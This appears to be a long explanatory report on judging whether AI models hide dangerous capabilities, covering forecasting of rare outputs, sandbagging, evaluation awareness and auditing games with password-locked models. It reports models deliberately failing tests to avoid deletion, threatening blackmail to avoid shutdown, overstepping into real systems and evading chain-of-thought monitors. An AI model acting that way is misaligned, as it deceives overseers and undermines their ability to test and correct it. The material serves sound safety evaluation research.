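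One answer is to cap the reliability that anyone can claim from a clean result. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the tests showed. Any further safety has to come from other safeguards.

This argument may not carry over to dangerous capabilities, because its statistical model assumes that every program has some failure rate above zero. A small language model may be unable to design a weapon, however many attempts it makes. An assessor with good reason to put 80% on complete inability doesn't need a billion trials to keep that belief. But that reason has to come from evidence other than the trials, such as a missing prerequisite, and the trials do little to reduce the remaining 20% if the capability would appear only rarely.

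### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Since millions of runs are expensive, researchers have tried to learn more from each one. A tester who records only that the model refused a prompt ignores the chance that the same prompt would produce a harmful answer on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, by sampling many replies or by calculating it from the model's output probabilities. They then predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

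Their forecast relies on a regularity in the extremes. They convert each elicitation probability $P_e$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P_e)$, and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed them. At the upper end the points lie close to a straight line:

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Roughly a share $1/n$ of prompts would score higher than the worst of $n$, so setting the left side of the line's equation to $1/n$ gives that prompt's score. Suppose the worst of 10 prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. A hundredfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent. On a straight line, the next hundredfold increase halves it again, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is $10^{-1.5}$, or about 3%.

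Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested forecasts from small sets of prompts to larger ones, using requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The 34% rate is still high, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is.

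Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and searched them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases there, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, and those prompts always came from the same source as the test prompts. I would not expect the line to predict anything about a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the sampled prompts.

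Angell and colleagues study how much a model's answers to a single prompt vary. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Ten thousand replies per request is too many for routine use, so the researchers use *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations, collect answers from that version, and correct for how much more often it misbehaves. If $P$ is the original model's probability of giving an answer and $Q$ is the unsafe version's, each harmful answer counts as $P/Q$ instead of 1. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 5,000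 times as likely to come from that version as from the original. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is then $\frac{250}{500} \times \frac{1}{5000}$, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

This estimation method needs access to the model's weights, and an estimate for one prompt doesn't carry over to another. Angell and colleagues had a second model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. An assessor who had tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk, even though the estimate for that wording was accurate.

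An assessor with only black-box access can instead estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They run a batch of prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations that are at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach the worst thousandth, so the method can estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. They applied it to overlong and repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

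This works because answer length varies by degree, so progress can be measured at each stage. A capability that appears all at once provides no intermediate progress to measure. The probabilities also apply only to the artificial prompts that Eshra and colleagues generate from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. The researchers warn against treating these probabilities as rates in actual use.

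OpenAI's simulated deployment is meant to predict rates of misbehaviour in actual use, and Williams and colleagues checked its predictions against what happened. Over three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, which was predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 conversations but occurred at 35.2 per 100,000, or 21 times as often. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, so simulating more conversations would not have fixed it.

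Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did not beat the guess that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model. They did beat it for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, and those large changes are what a developer needs a forecast for. But these results cover only behaviour that the graders can recognise. A model that has a capability but no occasion to use it would show a rate of zero.

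### Two clean results

An assessor who distrusts one scan will want another. In the running example, let a second scan have the same 60% sensitivity and 10% false-positive rate. If the errors of the two scans are independent, a model with the capability passes both with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, and a model without it passes both with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Two clean results then leave

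$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.16}{0.2 \times 0.16 + 0.8 \times 0.81} = 4.7\%$$

If the second scan misses whatever the first missed and raises the same false alarms, it adds no information and the probability stays at 10%. An assessor who wrongly assumes the two scans are independent will report less than half that figure.

Most pairs of scans fall between these extremes, even when different people build them with different methods. Littlewood and Strigini explain why, using the example of critical software that separate teams write in several versions so that one version can make up for another's faults. In the experiments they cite, this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Separate teams make similar mistakes. Even if they didn't, some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the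 other version is more likely to fail on it too. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence of some benefit but no agreement on how much.

Hidden capabilities presumably also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose half are easy, and each scan catches those 90% of the time, while the other half are hard, and each scan catches those 30% of the time. The average sensitivity is still 60%, and one clean result still leaves a 10% probability that the model has a hidden capability. But the probability of missing the capability twice is the average of $0.1^2$ and $0.7^2$, which is 0.25 instead of 0.16, so two clean results leave a 7.2% probability. The two scans are linked only by the difficulty of the target. After the first clean result, any capability the model has is more likely to be a hard one, which the second scan is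 also likely to miss.

An assessor should choose a second scan that can catch what the first is likely to miss. A less sensitive scan that fails for different reasons may be more useful than running the best one again. For example, if the assessor is worried that the model recognises test questions, the second scan could examine its activations.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

So far the sensitivity has been a number in an example, but nobody knows it for a real hidden capability. To measure it directly, researchers would need to run the scan on a collection of AI systems that have hidden capabilities and count how many it catches. But they can only collect cases that some method has already found, so the sensitivity they calculate will probably be too high.

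The available estimates of a scan's sensitivity come from *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Suppose a scan detects the flaw in all 20 of the model organisms tested. The rule of three applies here too, but the exact calculation is better for a sample this small. It gives a miss rate of up to 14%, so the sensitivity might be only 86%. At that sensitivity, a clean result lowers the assessor's suspicion in the running example from 20% to 3.7%.

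The 3.7% figure assumes that a capability that arose in ordinary training would be as easy to find as one that researchers put there. Suppose the assessor gives this assumption a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is false, the scan would catch the capability only 10% of the time, no more often than it raises a false alarm. For a single scan, the assessor can average the two sensitivities, which gives 48%. A clean result then leaves about a 13% chance that the system has the capability. Almost all of the difference between 3.7% and 13% comes from a guess about how closely the model organisms resemble a system that acquired the capability in ordinary training. Testing another hundred model organisms of the same kind would barely change that guess.

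For some capabilities there may be no model organisms to test on. Barnett and Thiergart observe that developers can't train a model to reveal an ability for which they have no examples, such as finding a type of security flaw that no human has yet thought of. For the same reason, researchers would struggle to build a model organism with that ability. The assessor then has no measured sensitivity to use in the formula and can only report results for a range of values. In the running example, the probability after the same clean result ranges from 20% if the sensitivity is 10% to 2.7% if it is 90%.

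## When the system may understate what it can do

The calculations so far assume that a model treats a test like any other input. If a model recognises the test and gives worse answers than it could, sensitivity falls even though the scan is unchanged, and a clean result is weaker evidence than the assessor thinks. Sensitivity falls most with the models that are best at recognising tests.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

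A model is *sandbagging* when it could have scored higher within the elicitation budget but answers in a way that makes its low score look like a real limit. It can do this without intending to deceive. A Business Standard article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists two ways this could happen: humans could instruct a model to underperform, or the model could do so unprompted. In both cases, the assessor is equally wrong about what the model can do.

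A model can recognise a test and still answer as it would anywhere else. The blogger cheema (2026) calls this consistency *evaluation invariance* in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The term *evaluation awareness* is therefore more useful if it means only recognising a test, although Apollo Research's definition also includes a change in behaviour.

Low scores usually have more ordinary causes than sandbagging. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 chemistry questions right. If it lacks the ability, no set-up within the budget would have raised the score much. If the cause is weak elicitation, a better prompt or a calculator would have raised it, and without that help the model would do just as badly on the same questions from a customer. If the model refused some questions, the assessor can see which ones and ask for a version without safety training. If the model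 is sandbagging, the assessor sees 70 wrong answers that look like mistakes.

Understating a capability is sometimes hard to distinguish from refusing to use it. Safety training may make a model give vague answers about dangerous chemistry instead of declining. An assessor who mistakes that vagueness for ignorance will underestimate what the model can do, even if the model would answer every customer the same way.

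### What a model needs in order to sandbag

To sandbag, a model has to recognise the test and lower its score without making this obvious. It also needs a reason to do so, or a habit learned in training.

Researchers have often observed current models recognizing that they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. These figures would be more informative alongside the rate at which each model mistook real use for a test, since a model that called everything a test would score 100%.

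A model can mistake a real environment for a simulation. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of a security test that reached real systems. According to that account, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model correctly worked out that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

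There is less evidence about whether models can underperform convincingly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't consider the result strong evidence, partly because nobody fine-tuned the model to do its best at the task.

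Deliberately giving a wrong answer takes less skill than sabotage. In another exercise in the same report, Anthropic instructed an older model to display unusual behaviours, and an automated auditor identified them in seven cases out of ten. One of the three it missed was passive sandbagging on research, which was easy to mistake for ordinary weakness.

The clearest case of a model acting on a reason to underperform comes from a constructed setting. In a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, as O'Brien recounts, OpenAI's model o3 took a chemistry test. According to a hidden note that came with the test, high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that o3 could sandbag when the experimenters gave it a reason, but not how often models have such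 a reason in ordinary tests.

Anthropic saw no evidence in Opus 4.6 of sandbagging that would affect its safety decisions. Scores on two tests of knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons did fall modestly during training, and Anthropic had no explanation for the drop. The company doesn't believe that sandbagging caused it, but an outsider couldn't tell from the scores alone whether it did.

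### How concealment weakens a clean result

Suppose a model with the capability recognises the test with probability $r$ and always hides the capability when it does. The scan can then catch it only in the remaining cases, so the sensitivity falls from $s$ to

$$s(1-r)$$

In the running example, 200 of 1,000 models have the capability. If $r$ is two thirds, about 133 of them hide it, and the scan catches 60% of the other 67, or 40. The remaining 160 pass, along with 720 of the 800 models that lack the capability. A clean result lowers the probability that a model has the capability from 20% to only about 18%, instead of the 10% it would reach if no model hid anything. Positive results also become less informative, because there are still 80 false alarms but only 40 correct ones.

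| Chance of recognising the test and hiding | Sensitivity | After a clean result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| One third | 40% | 14% | 50% |
| Two thirds | 20% | 18% | 33% |
| Five sixths | 10% | 20% | 20% |

These figures hold only if a hiding model never sets off the scan. If it sets off the scan as often as a harmless model does, the sensitivity at two thirds is 27%, and the probability after a clean result is 17%.

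A model may recognise a test without hiding its ability. If it hides its ability in a share $h$ of the cases in which it recognises the test, the sensitivity is $s(1-rh)$. With a recognition rate $r$ of 80%, as in the UK tests of Opus 4.6, a model that always hid its ability in those cases would reduce the sensitivity to 12%, and a clean result would leave an almost 20% probability that it has the ability. If it hid its ability in 5% of those cases, the sensitivity would be 58% and the probability after a clean result would be 10.5%. An assessor who knows only the recognition rate therefore can't tell how much a clean result lowers the probability.

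Repeated testing helps if the model sometimes fails to recognise a test. If it had an independent two-thirds chance of recognising each one, it would recognise all ten in a series of ten only 1.7% of the time. Anthropic makes a similar argument about reliability. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored available tools and deleted files by accident, and the company treats these errors as indirect evidence that the model couldn't hide a goal across many tests and monitored conversations. But recognition probably depends on features that tests share, such as their layout or an implausibly convenient temptation, so ten tests in the same style might be little better than one.

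### Experiments that change what the model recognises

A model may behave better in conversations where it mentions a test, but this alone doesn't show that recognising the test improved its behaviour. An artificial scenario might cause both the mention and the better behaviour. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the model's recognition of the test while keeping the scenario the same.

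Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's chain of thought in an experiment. Removing speculation about being tested nearly doubled the rate of covert actions, and inserting it cut the rate by about a quarter. Apollo Research points out that this method requires permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't include. Some recognition of the test may also remain in the model's activations after the speculation is deleted, so a model with no suspicion could have a higher rate than the experiment measured.

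*Steering* can act on a model's recognition that it is being tested, even when that recognition never appears in the text it produces. The experimenter finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, then strengthens or weakens it as the model runs. Anthropic weakened representations of being under test in Opus 4.6 and in Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and found some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations behind its safety argument both with and without this steering. Comparing the results indicates how far the conclusions depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

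NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model plays an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. After Anthropic's researchers turned off internal patterns for concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that awareness of the test may have partly caused the earlier good behaviour. Turning off these patterns could also have disturbed other processing in the model, so comparing the result with the effect of turning off unrelated patterns would make it more convincing.

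An easier method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also very rarely cheated on most of peralice's other tasks with planted temptations, but it exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark.

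The comparison used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, recognition can have little effect on one model and a large effect on its successor, so assessors would have to measure the effect again for each release.

### Recognition that leaves no written trace

Apollo Research calls evaluation awareness *verbalized* if the model mentions it in its chain of thought and *unverbalized* if it does not. Anthropic looked for unverbalized awareness in Mythos Preview with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, and with a tool that turns activations into words. Anthropic found unverbalized awareness at a rate of 6.5% and verbalized awareness at 0.8%.

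An assessor who discarded every transcript that mentioned a test would remove only about one in nine of the cases Anthropic detected. In its 2026 auditing research, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts that did not mention a test, and acknowledged that this was far from enough.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also give the wrong trend. In the UK tests, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, but it identified tests at a higher rate. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that evaluation awareness was becoming less of a problem.

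More recent measurements are meant to link recognition to behaviour. In the audits that cheema discusses, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link the awareness to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These rates aren't comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, because the method is different.

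According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This matters for estimating $h$, because the 43% could include choices that made the model more honest, more cautious or more evasive, and only choices that change the score are relevant to a capability test.

### What this implies for capability tests

The experiments tested for covert actions, blackmail and cheating, which are propensities rather than abilities. They show that recognising a test can change what some models choose to do, but not that it lowers scores on tests of ability.

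Recognising a test can even raise a system's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a benchmark that tests finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. An assessor who corrected every score upwards for possible sandbagging would have overstated the model's ability further.

Models may also be less likely to conceal abilities than bad tendencies. Anthropic argues that a model inclined to sabotage has a clearer reason to hide that inclination than a model skilled in virology has to hide its skill. It adds that Opus 4.6 probably could not sandbag on the mathematics and programming tests, because its training rewarded good performance on similar tasks. The company finds sandbagging harder to rule out on tests of sabotage ability, for which it did no such training. Dangerous biology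 may be another difficult case, since safety training often rewards a model for withholding what it knows.

Assessors could check whether a model is understating its abilities by running the same capability test with and without steering its activations to suppress its awareness of being evaluated. If the model scored clearly higher with steering, concealment would be a plausible explanation, because interfering with activations is more likely to damage performance than to add knowledge. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence against concealment, since the steering might have missed the relevant representation.

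### Evidence from outside the test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine oversight without being detected. It lists as limitations the possibilities that these abilities are stronger, and that evaluation awareness is more common, than Anthropic believes.

According to Business Standard's summary of the report, a model might sandbag because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, which could lower its score on a test of deception. Or it might have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. Anthropic therefore intends to keep parallel lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in actual use. In February, Anthropic had compared the problem with judging people, since neuroscience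 can't rule out that someone is lying either. It based its assessment on the model's measured capabilities, training and similarity to earlier models, and on the quality of the audit.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now but finds the evidence partly circular, because much of it comes from tests that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and underperform on. He accepts that readings of internal activity are somewhat reassuring. He also expects conscious sandbagging to be discovered over time, but is less confident about models that underperform because they lack motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent.

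Monitoring partly avoids the circularity, because a model can't use a dangerous ability in the world and keep it entirely hidden. But it reveals only abilities that the model uses, and only if someone notices. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and nobody noticed until a review prompted by the events at OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Casar notes that the earliest resulting incident went undetected for about three months. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

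METR (2026) raised the same concern about sensitivity when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that it thought evaluation awareness might have made the company's alignment assessment less sensitive. METR's check of the August report's section on misalignment was more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the check as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

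The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August report gave a worse safety verdict than February's. Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, the company's individual claims would have supported "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased.

### Realistic tests and written reasoning

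More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. For its audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the real instructions and tools of its coding product and based some scenarios on high-stakes work inside the company. A filter also rejected simulated user messages and tool outputs that looked artificial. In the running example, cutting the chance of recognition from two thirds to one third would double the sensitivity to 40%, and a clean result would then leave a probability of 14%. Tests are harder to make realistic when they have to ask for something few real users request, as many tests of dangerous capabilities do.

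Reading the chain of thought is still useful because many models write down what they are doing. According to O'Brien, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading this text. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model fully reports its reasoning, but it argues that long step-by-step reasoning in Opus 4.6 has to pass through the written text, because the model can do only limited reasoning in a single pass through its layers. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems did not hurt its performance, which suggests that the original wording carried no hidden code. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning did help slightly, so the model does some useful computation without leaving a readable trace.

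How much protection this provides depends on the test. To underperform on a week-long programming project, a model might have to plan plausible mistakes and keep them consistent, which would be hard without writing anything down. It needs no such plan to choose the wrong answer on a multiple-choice exam. Anthropic says the individual acts involved in sandbagging on research may be quite simple, and rates monitoring as only a weak safeguard against such sandbagging.

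Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative. If a developer rewards chains of thought that look harmless, the model may learn to leave out remarks that would reveal sandbagging. thezvi notes that Anthropic's August report discloses considerable grading pressure on its models' chains of thought. An assessor who relies on the absence of suspicious reasoning therefore needs to know whether training penalised such reasoning.

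## Bringing out hidden capabilities by prompting and further training

An assessor who suspects that a model could do better than its test score can try to raise the score, starting with the methods that take the least effort. The assessor runs the test with a plain prompt to get a baseline, then tries prompts with clearer instructions or a few worked examples before the question. If the score stays low, an assessor with permission to train the model can fine-tune it on a few correct answers, called *demonstrations*, and repeat the test on different questions.

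Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the demonstrations become more likely. For a question $x$ with a correct answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it reduces

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This sum is zero if the model is certain to write the demonstration word for word, and it grows as the demonstration becomes less likely. The new weights also change the model's answers to every other question, which is the effect the assessor relies on. One solved programming problem contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so if the model's score on hundreds of other problems jumps after training on that one, it could probably program already. The same jump after training on 100,000 solved problems might only show that the model learned to program from them.

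A prompt can also supply a capability rather than bring out one the model already has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator can bring out its existing knowledge of French, while a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary supplies that knowledge.

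### Models with a known hidden ability

If a score stays low after all this, either the model lacks the ability or the elicitation failed, and with an ordinary model nobody can tell which. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building *password-locked models*, which they trained to perform well when the prompt contained a certain string, the password, and to perform like a much weaker model when it did not. An unsuspecting assessor would see only the weaker performance. Since the score with the password shows what the model can do, researchers can try an elicitation method without the password and measure how much of the gap between the two scores it closes.

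In these early experiments, on models with about seven billion weights, fine-tuning on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer is only one letter long. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

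The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well below its own hidden level of ability, however many demonstrations it received.

### The auditing game

The researchers in the 2024 experiments knew which models had hidden capabilities. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published a test in which the assessors did not know this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the capability tests. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

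Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Without the password, Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, and Oak only on security exercises in which a model searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, so that it clearly had a hidden ability.

The other three models were benign. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model, with extra layers that did nothing. For comparison, the blue team also had an unaltered copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which it knew to be benign.

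To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagger an overall credence of at least 90% and each benign model one of at most 50%. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations but not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them.

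| Model | Truth | Credence without training | Credence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it wrongly flagged all three benign models and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. Calling all five benign without examining them would have given three correct answers. The team's stated credences are probably exaggerated, because the winning conditions rewarded confident accusations.

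The blue team had done much better in a practice round, where it had 40 person-hours to examine two simpler sandbaggers and three unmodified public models. It caught one sandbagger by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Its defeat in the final game therefore depended heavily on the red team's efforts to make the models hard to classify. A dishonest developer might make similar efforts, but an assessor would not face decoys when testing an ordinary model.

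### What the blue team found without training

The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but a good deal in those of the benign models. An automated reader treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on a difficult science test as possible evidence that the model was aiming to look neither weak nor strong. The team also grew suspicious of Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was the trusted comparison model with padding, but the team had expected it to be more capable than that model, so its ordinary weakness looked deliberate.

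The team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including some that should not have helped an honest model, such as Bible verses and instructions to do badly. The team expected only a sandbagger to improve a lot, but benign models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes after an irrelevant prompt, and Cedar gained less than Yew. The one useful result was Oak's 8-point gain on the security exercises, which led the team to estimate a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on them.

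Probes did better. The team told each model to play either an honest or a dishonest character, then gave it a simple statement about the world, and trained the probes to detect from the activations which instruction the model had received. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, and no other model's scores rose as consistently. Taylor and colleagues consider probes arguably the most successful method of the first phase.

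The team did not trust the probes enough to act on this. Double negatives and repeated answer options also set off the probes, causing false alarms on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. When the team told Oak to underperform, its deception scores did not rise, so the team rightly ignored those probes, which left it without a working probe for one of the two sandbaggers.

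In hindsight, the team should have believed the probes on Cedar. But the probes responded to grammar as well as deception, and the team had no clean way at the time to separate the two. It would have needed to see which words set off the probes. Taylor and colleagues think more of this checking could have raised the team's confidence, though the evidence would probably still not have been indisputable.

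### What training added

In the second phase, the team trained the model on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test problem and kept the version whose score rose most. Cedar's scores rose on several tests, roughly in proportion to how much it had been underperforming. The team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. Maple's results looked less suspicious than before, and the team dropped its accusation.

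The new method led the team from a right answer about Oak to a wrong one. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the security exercises, the only tasks on which Oak underperformed. It instead trained Oak on reasoning and programming problems, saw no improvement on the security exercises, and lowered its credence in the right answer from 93% to 49%. The team had treated the lack of improvement as reassuring, even though the training had not covered the relevant task.

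After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers ran the missing experiment. One demonstration raised Oak's score on the security exercises by about 35 points, which they believe would have persuaded the blue team. They also tried several methods that the team had not used:

- **Probes trained on examples of deliberate underperformance.** These were about as useful as the deception probes. They gave some correct signals on Cedar and missed Oak.
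- **Random noise added to the weights.** The hope is that noise disrupts the underperformance before it damages the ability. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 1.04 times on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to settle a case.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** This method breaks activations into features that people can label. It turned up features for programming errors and hedging in the two sandbaggers. But the most active feature in the original model, which was hiding nothing, concerned refusing unethical requests. The researchers remain divided on whether the method would have helped.

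None of this is strong evidence that the blue team could have won. People who know which models are guilty can keep adjusting a method until it identifies those models, and can recognise a suspicious feature when they see it.

### Removing concealment without proving it

Training on one correct demonstration of the task brought both sandbaggers up to at least the level they reached with the password. The same training was much less reliable for proving that a model had been sandbagging, because honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning problems. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the computer opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by replaying the demonstration.

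Even when a model is hiding capabilities, the size of its gain from training can overstate how much it was hiding. Oak improved by about 35 points after training but by only 13 with the password. By that measure, more than half of the gain from training did not come from removing the lock.

Overcoming a model's sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is easier than proving it. An assessor needs only the higher score to measure capability, but proving sandbagging means ruling out every innocent reason why the score might have risen, such as a confusing answer format or inadequate earlier training for the task. Suppose a developer restricts any model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking skill, and a new model scores 30% before training on one demonstration and 60% afterwards. The developer should restrict the model whether or not it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend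 that developers train on the evaluation task itself, which addresses both deliberate and accidental underperformance.

It is still useful to know whether a model was deliberately hiding its abilities. A model that does so for reasons of its own may also do poor work on purpose when its developer asks it to check other systems, and a capability score will not show this. Taylor and colleagues add that evidence of real sandbagging would help people coordinate a response and check whether their elicitation was working.

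Whether to use the score after training also depends on the decision. This higher score is relevant if the developer plans to publish the weights, but it may overstate what customers could get from the model if they can only send prompts. That error is on the safe side, but it can keep a harmless model off the market.

### When one demonstration is not enough

An assessor who has no demonstration of the dangerous task might train the system on a demonstration of a similar, harmless task. This worked for Cedar, whose score on the security exercises rose by 17 points after training on one science question. It failed for Oak, because a reasoning demonstration raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its security score.

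The 2024 experiments found good transfer between subjects when the training subject and the test subject were both locked. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a subject outside the lock, they too had little success. Training on a task that the model already does as well as it can does not push it to stop underperforming elsewhere. The blue team also tried training models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had unlocked hidden abilities in some earlier studies. No model improved, and scores on most tests fell.

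The assessor often needs a correct answer to the dangerous task itself, but Barnett and Thiergart observe that for some abilities nobody has one. Even when another AI system can supply the answer, training a reasoning model on it could disrupt the model's own way of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, as long as someone can recognise a good answer. In one version that Greenblatt and colleagues tested, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, where the locked model still solved some problems. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. If a model's success rate stays at one in 100,000, the 32,000 answers produced over 50 cycles have only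 a 27% chance of including a correct one.

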